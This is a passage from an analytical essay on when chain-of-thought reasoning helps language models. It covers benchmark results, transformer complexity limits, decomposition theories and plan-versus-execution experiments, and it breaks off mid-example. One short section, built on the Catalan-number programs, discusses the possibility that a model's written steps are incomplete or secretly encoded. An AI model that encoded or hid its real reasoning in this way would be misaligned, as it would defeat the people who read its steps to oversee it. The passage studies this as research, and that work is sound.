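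Some of the gain that researchers attribute to written steps may therefore come from the instruction to write them. Changes of this size hardly matter next to a 50-point gain on GSM8K, but they matter much more for the average gains of one to four points that Sprague and colleagues found on knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense tasks.

### Prompting a model that already reasons

A step-by-step prompt has less to add to a reasoning-trained model, which writes steps anyway. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested this at the Wharton School with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. They put each question to each model 25 times per condition. These are some of the gains from "Think step by step" over a request to answer directly:

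| Model | Reasoning-trained | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | +4.4 (could be chance) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 |

For the reasoning-trained models, the prompt also made responses take 20% to 80% longer. The "decreasing value" in the title refers to the value of the prompt. A model such as o3-mini reasons with or without the prompt, so the small difference doesn't show how well it would do without reasoning.

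Sprague and colleagues' 2024 experiments found a near-zero gain on GPQA, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the older models, scored close to chance in them. Meincke and colleagues found a gain of 11.7 points for the same model on questions from the same source. This makes a fault in the 2024 measurement more likely, so that result should not count as evidence against chain-of-thought on hard science questions.

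Average accuracy also hides a loss of consistency. With the step-by-step prompt, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percentage points. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the steps introduce occasional errors on questions the model would otherwise get right.

A more detailed prompt can make a model that already has its own way of reasoning perform noticeably worse. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning…*, gave 19 models the facts of Chinese insider-trading cases. Their standard prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning and a conclusion. A second prompt added steps designed by legal experts, starting with how the inside information arose and ending with the penalty. They measured how much of the experts' analysis each model reproduced.

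GPT-4o went from 66.1% to 71.8% with the experts' steps, and all four models with special legal training improved at least slightly. But four of the seven reasoning-trained models got worse, including DeepSeek-R1 (65.8% to 58.6%) and QwQ-32B (65.7% to 55.5%). Legal experts who examined the responses found misapplied provisions and invented analysis, which Yu and colleagues attribute to forcing the models to depart from their own way of reasoning.

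Both prompts asked for reasoning, so this is not a gain from chain-of-thought itself. The outcome also measures agreement with the experts' analysis, not whether the verdict was right. The study therefore doesn't establish whether law is one of the tasks that gain from chain-of-thought, but it does show that a fixed procedure can help one model and hurt another on the same multi-step task.

### Reasoning on or off, by type of task

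Researchers can try to measure what reasoning adds in a newer model by switching it off or turning it down. With its reasoning mode off, a model may still write out steps, as with Qwen4-Max. A comparison between low and high reasoning effort doesn't include direct answers, so it measures only what further reasoning adds. It is often the only comparison available for several of the newest flagship models, which don't let users switch reasoning off.

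Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) make the broadest comparison of this kind in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 original problems that need several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. One is a river-crossing puzzle with added weight limits that make the textbook solution fail. Another asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

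Patel and colleagues report ability in logits, a scale that allows for the difficulty of each problem. On a typical problem where a model scores 50%, an improvement of 0.35 logits would raise its score to about 59%, and one of 0.8 logits to about 69%. They tested 11 models at several levels of reasoning effort. The values in the text of their paper differ from those in its chart, so the table gives both:

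| Label on the problem | Gain from low to high effort, text (logits) | Same gain, chart (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal reasoning | +0.81 | +1.01 |
| Intuitive | +0.80 | +1.07 |
| Lateral thinking | +0.72 | +0.92 |
| Planning | +0.69 | +0.91 |
| Puzzles | +0.67 | +0.93 |
| Mathematics | not given | +0.78 |
| Web search | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Chemistry | +0.35 | +0.44 |
| Biology | +0.34 | +0.48 |
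| Geography | +0.33 | +0.43 |

In both sets of values, planning and puzzles gained about twice as much as knowledge, which fits the 2024 pattern. But problems labelled "intuitive" gained at least as much as puzzles, and in the chart they gained more than mathematics. This does not fit a pattern in which only formal, multi-step problems gain much.

However, the label is weak evidence on its own, because only 38 problems have it and problems in the benchmark average almost eight labels each. Many of the intuitive problems may therefore also need planning or several steps. The related category, "Spatial & Intuitive", covers physical, spatial and temporal reasoning. Working out where things are after a series of events can require a model to track state, even if a person finds it easy.

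Comparing low and high effort also leaves out any gain from no reasoning to low effort. Patel and colleagues ran one model, Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning off, and it scored about one logit lower than at medium effort, which is more than any of their models gained between low and high effort. They don't break this result down by type of problem, so a small amount of reasoning might help on knowledge questions while more adds little.

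Reasoning seems to help less when a problem includes images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Patel and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. Moving from low to medium effort added 0.36 logits on text problems and 0.29 on problems with images.

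A likely explanation is that the model makes its mistake before any step it could write down. If it misses a mug in the picture, it will get the wrong total however carefully it counts the others. This fits the stored-results reading, since storing a wrong value does not correct it. It fits the other readings nearly as well, because neither extra processing nor deliberation can do much with information the model never picked up.

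### Small gains and losses on short questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested reasoning on 100 short trick questions. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Some models recommend walking because the distance is short, but that would leave the car behind. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

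These small averages combine large gains and large losses. On questions about what people mean in social situations, GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 33.3. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on naive physics and 13.3 on negation and exceptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.0 on questions that depend on the scope of a word or phrase. Tang suggests that reasoning helps a model reconsider an overly literal reading but can also lead it away from a correct first answer.

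If these results held up, they would be hard to reconcile with the 2024 pattern, because social intent is not symbolic and negation is part of logic. But each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but also counts 300 responses per model, which means three runs. Only three runs fits the results, because 26.7% is 4 out of 15 responses, and no whole number of responses out of 50 gives that percentage. So the gain on social intent is only four or five extra correct responses, and a single question that goes from always wrong to always right moves a category by 20 points. The benchmark shows that reasoning has a small average effect on such questions, but the results by category are only suggestive.

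There is firmer evidence that a symbolic task can lose. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested operations on letters that a short program can do exactly, such as counting characters or checking whether a string is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards). The models had to reply in a fixed format with a single field for the result, which left little room for steps when reasoning was off. Here are the results for Qwen3.6-27B on 800 strings, half of them palindromes:

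| Worked examples in the prompt | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

With four examples, the loss was too large to be chance. It came almost entirely from real palindromes. The model recognised 90.75% of them without reasoning and 77.25% with it. By contrast, Gemma 4 31B scored close to the maximum on the four easiest tasks without reasoning, and reasoning made almost no difference.

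It is unclear why reasoning hurt only when the prompt contained examples. Examples with bare answers may lead the model to reason less carefully. Ariel and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K, where five such examples cut the share of long requested answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. But Larni and colleagues don't report whether the reasoning became shorter or worse, so this explanation is a guess.

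Letter tasks also require the model to recall how each token is spelled before it can compare letters, because a token of English text in these tests contained about three characters. Arithmetic mostly lacks this difficulty. The written steps can be in the right order and still start from a wrong spelling.

The hardest task in the benchmark was to copy out the characters between two given positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. In principle, a model could keep count by numbering every character in writing. With four examples, the best score was 6.75%, from GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning on, and no other model with a complete result scored above 0.5%. All of these models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Even so, the result shows that besides being able to store state in the text, a model has to choose a workable procedure and follow it for thousands of characters.

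### What survives of the 2024 pattern

Newer models still show large gains on mathematics. Qwen4-Max gained 16.0 points on MATH-500 over forced answers, and the smaller gains in other reports arise partly because the baselines requested direct answers without forcing them, or because the prompts were given to models that already reason. Knowledge questions still gain among the least, although the gap between them and mathematics looks smaller than before. In Sprague and colleagues' experiments, the gain on knowledge was about a seventh of the gain on mathematics, while in the *GIM* chart, geography and chemistry gained a little over half as much as mathematics. These ratios are not directly comparable, because the first is based on accuracy with and without steps and the second on logits at low and high effort. The *GIM* problems also combine several skills by design, so even a geography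 problem may need more than recall.

Whether a task is symbolic no longer predicts well whether it gains from reasoning. One model did worse with reasoning at checking palindromes, a fully formal task. Lateral thinking tasks gained about as much as puzzles, even though they have no agreed formal system. Sprague and colleagues' data already contained such exceptions, notably the murder mysteries, but they seem to be more common in models trained to reason than in models that were only prompted to.

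The gains on less formal problems have two plausible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught models to use written steps in new ways, such as questioning a first answer. Or the problems may need more intermediate results than their labels suggest, in which case the steps help for the same reason they do in arithmetic. Kurtulush's method of counting the steps in each problem could help separate these explanations, but none of these newer studies applied it outside mathematics. The gains on intuitive and lateral-thinking problems are therefore evidence against a pattern based on subject matter, but not yet against one based on how many results a model has to carry forward.

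## Intermediate results, state and why a transformer needs to write them down

To test whether gains from chain-of-thought depend on how many results a model has to carry forward, we need to define exactly what it carries and explain why a transformer can't keep it all inside a single forward pass. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, gives one explanation. Two statistical theories give others that don't depend on the number of layers.

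### State, logs and explanations

Suppose a procedure reads the inputs x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> in order and updates a memory s after each one:

s<sub>k</sub> = δ(s<sub>k−1</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>), answer = g(s<sub>n</sub>)

Here δ is the rule for one step, and g turns the final memory into an answer. The memory s<sub>k</sub> is the state after step k if it holds everything from the past that the procedure needs to finish correctly. The state can include several intermediate results and other information, such as how far the procedure has got. A result drops out of the state once no later step needs it. In the apple problem, the model needs the 3 until it has added 6, and after that it needs only the 9.

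A log records what happened, and an explanation tells a reader how or why a process reached its answer. State only has to let the process continue. Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first depends on all the earlier ones:

C<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>0</sub>C<sub>n−1</sub> + C<sub>1</sub>C<sub>n−2</sub> + … + C<sub>n−1</sub>C<sub>0</sub>, with C<sub>0</sub> = 1

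A program might add one number to a list each time it runs. With 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 on the list, the next run computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The list is the program's state, because each run uses every number on it. But the list doesn't show the multiplications, and few people would accept it as an explanation of 42.

A second program could compute two numbers per run and write down only the later one. It would write 1, 5, 42 and recompute the missing numbers whenever it needed them. (Levy and colleagues give the intermediate values as 1, 2 and 5, which doesn't match their description.) A third program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well.

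Levy and colleagues conclude that a language model's written steps could be incomplete or coded in the same ways. Even a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" might be code for something else. The Catalan programs show only that this is possible. Levy and colleagues also suggest that private codes might be uncommon because training on ordinary language may push models towards using words in their ordinary sense. Experiments can test this directly by altering a written value and checking whether the answer changes.

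The same text can also serve all three purposes. For example, "23 − 20 = 3" stores a value for the next step, records an operation and helps a reader follow the solution.

### Five objects and six swaps

Put five objects, A to E, in positions 1 to 5, make six swaps, and ask which object ends up in position 3. A model that writes down the arrangement after each swap would produce something like this:

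| Step | Positions to swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | D C E B A |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | D A E B C |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | D A B E C |

The answer is B. Each row depends only on the row above and one swap, so every step is equally easy, however long the list of swaps is. The state consists only of the current arrangement and the place reached in the list. Logging the swaps would not help, because the question already lists them.

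To answer directly, the model has to get from the six swaps to "B" in one forward pass. One method is to trace position 3 backwards. Its final occupant was in position 4 before the last swap, in position 1 before the fourth, and in position 2 at the start, so it is B. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before it.

The network could work faster by combining swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it also combines 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, and then merging the results. Six swaps take three rounds of merging this way, and 1,000 swaps take ten. The number of dependent rounds can grow much more slowly than the list, but it still grows, while a trained network has a fixed number of layers.

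### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates with binary inputs and outputs. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which measures how many operations must run in sequence. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half the inputs are 1), and each can read any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length.

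A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, according to the results surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). This assumes a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision for the numbers inside the network, where n is the input length. If the precision is fixed too, the limit is AC<sup>0</sup>, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

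TC<sup>0</sup> still includes many long calculations that don't have to be done in order. For example, to find the remainder when the sum of a thousand numbers is divided by 7, a network can combine all the numbers at once, because their order doesn't affect the sum. Order does matter when tracking objects through a series of swaps. A shallow circuit can still do this for three or four objects, but nobody has found a way for it to track five.

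There is also good reason to think none exists. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use David Barrington's 1986 theorem that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different classes, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through lists of every length without writing anything down. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

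### What written steps add

As Li and colleagues put it, writing a result back into the context resets its depth to zero. The next pass can then use all its layers to build on the result instead of recomputing it.

How much this helps depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input. The table combines Li and colleagues' results with those that Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved:

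| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | Still at most TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About n | Any process with a fixed set of possible states, including the swaps, and anything a Turing machine (a standard simple model of a computer) can do in about n steps |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in a time that is some power of n |

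Log n steps add nothing because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain of that length at the same time and keep the one in which each step follows correctly from the previous ones. If each step writes a 0 or a 1 and the input has 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so there are only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible chains. With 1,000 steps there would be 2<sup>1000</sup>, far too many to try. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser limit for log n steps, and they too found no specific problem that so few steps would help with.

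Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for about n steps works much like the table of swaps. At each step, the transformer reads the last state it wrote, looks up the next input and writes the new state. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the written token as "a kind of recurrent state".

In the Turing machine construction, by contrast, the transformer writes only the changes at each step, meaning the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved, because the tape can be too long to copy out every time. To read a symbol, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's position, then looks for the last symbol written there. This log of changes can serve as state because one pass can recover what it needs by adding and searching, which isn't true of a log of swaps. Whether a written record can serve as state therefore depends on how much work the next pass must do to use it.

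Li and colleagues' main theorem is more general. They show that a transformer that writes T steps can imitate any circuit with T gates. Each step computes one gate from values already in the context and writes down the result, so the chain is a list of intermediate results.

These constructions rely on unusual assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer look up earlier tokens) and a slightly modified way of normalising the network's internal values. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. The limits on what transformers can compute without intermediate steps don't depend on these assumptions, and they apply however a model was trained. The constructions show only that suitable settings of the network exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training might not find them.

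### Small transformers trained with and without steps

Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on four problems. One was addition with remainders, which a shallow circuit can do. The other three probably require many dependent steps:

- combining rearrangements of five objects;
- squaring a number repeatedly and keeping the remainder after each squaring (starting from 5 and dividing by 23, this gives 2, 4, 16, 3);
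- working out the output of a circuit from a list of its gates.

The experiment compared three groups of models. The first were trained on only the right answers. The second learned to write every intermediate result before the answer. The third had to predict the same intermediate results during training, but couldn't read them back as input. Intermediate results give a model both more to learn from and somewhere to store its work, and the third group is an important control because it gets only the first benefit.

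On the five-object problem, models that couldn't read back the intermediate results mostly stayed near 20%, the score expected from random guessing. With written steps, even shallow models learned the task, and one layer was enough for repeated squaring. Shallow models could do addition with remainders without written steps, but the steps still helped on long inputs. The pattern fits the theory well, and the control group makes it unlikely that richer training data alone explains the gains.

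*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a sequence of steps a transformer can follow in a single pass. The models had to combine rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that take an even number of swaps, and during training they received the correct running result at every position. A two-layer model could follow at most about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. Each doubling of the layers therefore extended the range almost fourfold. Models that wrote down every running result solved all the lengths tested, up to 128.

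The limits above concern the worst case, so they rule out a model that answers directly and is right on every input, but not one that is right 99.9% of the time. He and colleagues show something stronger. When the list is drawn at random from these 60 rearrangements, a model without written steps does essentially no better than guessing once the list is long enough. This still depends on TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> being different, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the problem.

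But some failures in their experiments don't come from the depth limit. Models trained to write down only every second running result, or fewer, all did no better than guessing. A four-layer network that can follow 30 rearrangements in one pass has enough depth to combine two, so training must have failed to find a solution that exists.

The same problem affects their test of larger models. They described the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain-of-thought, Qwen3-32B got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. Without it, no model scored above 3% at any length. He and colleagues count this as support for the theory, but a network with dozens of layers should have enough depth for four rotations, since a two-layer network can learn to follow eight. Without written steps, the models also did just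 as badly on two versions of the task that a shallow circuit can solve. So they needed to write out the steps, probably because they had never learned to do the task in one pass.

Even with written steps, none of the Qwen3 models scored above 7.5% on problems with more than eight rotations, although in principle one line per rotation is enough for a list of any length.

### Splitting one hard choice into easier ones

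A model may also do better with written steps because each step is easier to learn from limited data. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing among a number of possible answers. They argue that the error grows with the number of options as

error ∝ m<sup>2/d</sup> D<sup>−1/d</sup>

where m is the number of options, D is the number of training examples and d is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. With more options, the regions of input that belong to different answers lie closer together and each has fewer examples, so the model confuses them more easily.

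A chain of thought can replace one choice among N answers with n smaller choices among m options each, where m<sup>n</sup> = N. The chance of going wrong somewhere is then at most the sum of the errors at each step, which is proportional to n × m<sup>2/d</sup>. Here is how this works out for 4,096 possible answers if d is 4, so that each error is proportional to the square root of m:

| Choices in the chain | Options per choice | Relative error |
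|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct answer) | 4,096 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 2 | 17.0 |

Splitting the problem greatly reduces the error at first, but after that the extra chances to make a mistake outweigh the benefit of easier choices. The best number of options per step is e<sup>d/2</sup>, or about 7.4 in this example. For small problems, even the first split can increase the error. With nine possible answers, a direct choice has a relative error of 3.0, while two successive choices among three options each give a total of 3.5.

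The same number, e<sup>d/2</sup>, is the threshold that determines whether longer reasoning helps. Nadgir and colleagues use "thinking" to mean a chain with more steps than the problem needs, in which several routes lead to the same answer. If each step has fewer options than the threshold, thinking increases the error. In the example, doubling the number of steps raises the error by about half when each step has three options, but lowers it by more than a third when each step has 100. When the number of options is above the threshold, thinking helps until the chain reaches (2/d) ln N steps and reduces accuracy beyond that.

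Small transformers trained on artificial tasks behaved as predicted. They did best when every step had the same number of options, and extra steps hurt when there were few options and helped when there were many. Nadgir and colleagues also tested language models, using five prompts asking for increasingly detailed work, from showing only the important steps to double-checking every step. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH-500 at a middle length. DeepSeek-V3 did too on most groups of AIME problems, but not clearly on the hardest. The AIME result is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the boundaries between groups to give the clearest signal. They acknowledge that their results don't prove an optimal length exists.

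The mathematics is also loose, because the derivation gives an upper limit on the error and the comparison then treats this limit as the error itself. The derivation assumes that the model can already identify plausible next steps, so it applies better to mathematics, logic and code than to creative writing. The number of options per step is hard to measure in real text, so nobody can calculate the threshold in advance for most benchmarks.

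The theory could help explain why multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge gain so little, since a choice among a few options leaves little to split into smaller choices. MMLU Pro is a problem for this explanation because its questions have at most ten options, yet those with an equals sign gained a lot. The theory can explain those gains only if the hard choice is among all the numbers the model might calculate, not among the printed options.

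### Linking facts that rarely appear together

A model can also have all the facts it needs and still be unable to connect them directly. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" A Wikipedia page about France names Paris as the capital but usually doesn't mention its weather, which is described on a page about Paris. A model trained on these pages has seen little text that directly links "France's capital" to a climate. If it first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it then only has to link Paris to its climate, and it has seen those two together many times.

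In terms of probability, the model wants to predict C from A but has rarely seen them together. If A affects C only through B, it can use

P(C | A) = Σ<sub>B</sub> P(C | B) P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. The model has learned both probabilities on the right from ordinary examples.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the intermediate variables gives less biased estimates than direct prediction in a simple case, where the variables form a chain and only neighbouring pairs appear together in the training data. If two variables never appear together, the idealised model in the proof has no evidence of how they are related, so its direct prediction treats every value as equally likely. Going step by step retains some of the true relationship.

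They then trained small transformers on data from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed a cluster of variables that influence one another. For each network, they chose 25 strongly related pairs and never included both members of a pair in the same example. The trained models then had to predict one member from the other, either directly or after generating values for other variables.

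When asked directly, models mostly relied on how common each value was overall. Generating relevant intermediate variables first made their predictions much more accurate. Irrelevant variables didn't help, so extra text alone was not enough. Models did almost as well when they chose the variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

Written steps helped little in two cases. Direct predictions were already almost perfect for pairs of variables that had appeared together in training. When the training examples showed nearly all the variables at once, written steps made little difference even for the pairs the researchers had kept apart. The network had the same number of layers throughout, so the need for written steps depended on how the training data was organised.

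Prystawski and colleagues averaged the predictions from ten separate chains, whereas ordinary chain-of-thought uses one. Errors were high when they averaged only a few, because a single chain can pick an unlikely value and continue from there. This matters less for a question like the one about France, where the intermediate fact has only one correct value.

The theory also seems to predict large gains on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions join facts in this way, but those gains were close to zero. The theory can still be right if the facts appeared together in the models' training data or in the prompt. Otherwise, the result is evidence against it as an explanation of how larger models answer such questions.

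In all three theories, later steps use written results, but the theories differ on what would let a model answer without writing them. More data could make a direct answer accurate if the difficulty is too many options or facts that rarely appear together, but no amount of data would help with a list of swaps that is too long for the network's layers.

### What the theory leaves open

Formal limits describe what happens as inputs grow without end. For any fixed maximum length, such as 100 swaps, some network with enough layers can find the answer in one pass. The theorems don't show whether a given model has enough layers for a given school problem, though for short problems it often should. In Kurtulush's experiment, Qwen-2.5-32B solved only about 54% of the GSM8K problems that needed two or three calculations when it answered directly. Each calculation may take several layers, but it seems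 unlikely that two or three would need more layers than the model has.

Whether a problem is shallow or serial also doesn't reliably predict how much chain-of-thought helps. Multiplying and dividing long numbers are both in TC<sup>0</sup>, so in principle neither needs written steps, yet arithmetic is where chain-of-thought helps most. Tracking three objects through swaps is also in TC<sup>0</sup>, but Kojima and colleagues found a sizeable gain there too. The models probably never learned the shallow methods for these tasks. This happened in a small transformer studied by He and colleagues, which failed at a task because training didn't find the shallow circuit that can solve it.

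Larger models seem to do more in a single pass. When He and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of four models with filler text, the models still answered 13% to 33% of MATH-500 problems correctly, and the largest did best. But the share of problems that depended on the reasoning was similar across all four, at 52% to 60%. Nobody can yet calculate these percentages from a model's depth and a description of the task. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting worst-case theory to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

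The third premise of the argument from the pattern is therefore sound, because a written result does become available to later passes. For long serial problems, writing results down is probably the only way a transformer can succeed. But the theorems don't show that this is why models gain on ordinary benchmarks, where limited training may matter more than limited depth. They also don't rule out deliberation. Drafting an argument, finding an objection and revising the draft are also steps that each depend on the one before, and a model that works this way needs to keep the draft and the objection somewhere.

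## What the written steps carry: plans or computed values

A written solution to a word problem contains both decisions about what to calculate and the results. Later passes can use both, so we can't tell from the theory which of them a model needs to have in writing. Sprague and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out, and other researchers have since altered or replaced individual steps to see what happens to the answer.

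### Separating the plan from the calculation

Sprague and colleagues divide the work on a symbolic problem into two stages, planning and execution. In planning, the model states in a formal language how the quantities in the question are related. Execution is working through that statement to get the answer.

One of their GSM8K problems says that Courtney counted 48 people, and that according to Kelly this overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, how many people were there? A plan could be a three-line Python program:

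```
reported = 48
overstatement = 0.20
actual = reported / (1 + overstatement)
```

The program settles how to solve the problem but doesn't contain the answer. To get it, someone still has to work out that 1 + 0.20 is 1.20 and that 48 / 1.20 is 40. The experiment compared five settings, illustrated here on this problem:

| Setting | What the model writes | Who executes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "40" | The model, without writing |
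| Chain-of-thought | "48 is 1.2 times the true number, and 48 / 1.2 = 40" | The model, in writing |
| Plan, then direct answer | The program, then "40" | The model, without writing |
| Plan, then written solution | The program, then "1 + 0.20 = 1.20, 48 / 1.20 = 40" | The model, in writing |
| Plan, then solver | The program only | A Python interpreter |

The prompts contained worked examples in every setting. For logic problems, the plan was a set of statements in formal logic, and the solver was Z3, an automated theorem prover.

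The appendix gives results for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. FOLIO asks whether a conclusion follows from statements in English. The ContextHub problems are either deductive, reasoning from facts to a conclusion, or abductive, reasoning back from an outcome to its cause. These are the averages over the four models, in percent:

| Dataset | Direct answer | Plan, then direct answer | Plan, then written solution | Chain-of-thought | Plan, then solver |
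|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.1 | 27.9 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8.1 | 10.4 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 60.1 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44.1 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 83.9 |
| ContextHub, abductive | 44.0 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 69.7 |
| FOLIO | 62.3 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 58.9 |

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought added 57.1 points. Writing only the plan added 1.8 points, about 3% of that gain, while writing both the plan and its solution produced about 90% of the full gain. Writing the plan gave the model many more forward passes before its answer, so extra passes alone did little on these problems.

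GSM8K-Hard helps isolate the effect of arithmetic because its problems need the same plans as those in GSM8K but use larger numbers. Accuracy with chain-of-thought fell by 45 points. Accuracy with the solver fell by 21 points, even though Python handles large numbers as easily as small ones, probably because some models wrote worse programs when the quantities became implausible. Errors in written arithmetic would then account for roughly the other 24 points of the chain-of-thought drop.

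The solver beat ordinary chain-of-thought in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. It won on GSM8K only with Mistral 7B, since the other models made few mistakes in their written arithmetic. It won with none of the four models on FOLIO. Z3 failed to run 17% to 47% of the models' formal statements there, and Sprague and colleagues substituted a random guess for each failure. Translating ordinary English into logic is part of planning, so planning seems to be the harder stage on FOLIO. However, chain-of-thought gained only one point on that dataset, so there is little improvement to explain.

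The results are less clear for logic than for mathematics. On the deductive problems, the plan alone recovered about half of the average gain from chain-of-thought, and for GPT-4o mini it recovered 80%. On the abductive problems, the plan alone did as well as chain-of-thought on average. Some of the improvement comes from direct answers that were worse than guessing. On the abductive problems, for example, where guessing gives about 33%, Mistral 7B scored 21.7% when answering directly and 46.9% after writing a plan. But GPT-4o mini's direct answers on the deductive problems were well above guessing, so a low baseline can't explain all of the improvement.

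Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought helps mainly with execution and is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. The evidence supports this well for arithmetic but only partly for logic.

### How much planning the experiment could detect

Written planning may matter even though a plan alone adds little, because a correct answer requires both planning and execution. If a model can't execute a plan without writing out the steps, a better plan won't help it much, even if it also plans badly without writing.

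Suppose a model plans correctly 70% of the time in its head and 95% of the time in writing, and executes correctly 30% of the time in its head and 95% in writing. If the two stages are independent, accuracy is the product of the two rates:

- nothing written: 0.70 × 0.30 = 21%
- plan written: 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5%
- execution written: 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%
- both written: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90%

Writing the plan adds only 7.5 points when execution is silent, but about 24 points when execution is written too. The experiment measured the smaller effect. It had no setting with written execution and silent planning, and it's hard to see how one could build it.

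The same model gives a rough correction. On GSM8K, a written plan multiplied average accuracy by about 1.07 (from 26.1 to 27.9). If it had the same effect when execution was also written, it would account for about 5 of the 77.6 points in that setting. For GPT-4o mini the ratio was 1.20, which would make planning worth about 15 points of the 59-point total improvement. So execution still accounts for most of the gain on GSM8K, but planning may contribute more than it appears to from the raw numbers, at least in GPT-4o mini.

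The plans were also unusual because they were formal programs that imitated the examples in the prompt, whereas ordinary written steps combine planning and computation. In "23 − 20 = 3", the model selects subtraction and computes the result, which it can then use to select the next step. On GSM8K, all four models scored lower when they had to write the whole program first, by 1.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.2 for Mistral 7B. Perhaps it helps to select each step after the last result is available, or perhaps smaller models are worse at working from Python.

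GSM8K is also a weak test of how much planning matters. Llama 3.1 70B's programs gave the right answer 94.4% of the time when Python ran them, so nearly all of its plans must have been right. The experiment didn't include problems where finding an approach can be most of the work, such as competition problems or proofs.

### Keeping the numbers and deleting the words

If written steps help by storing results, a model should still do well when the steps contain only the results. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5-1.5B on two tasks. One was long multiplication. The other was finding the largest total along a path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down from the top left corner to the bottom right.

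Suppose the top left of the grid is

| | |
|---|---|
| 15 | 5 |
| 41 | 61 |

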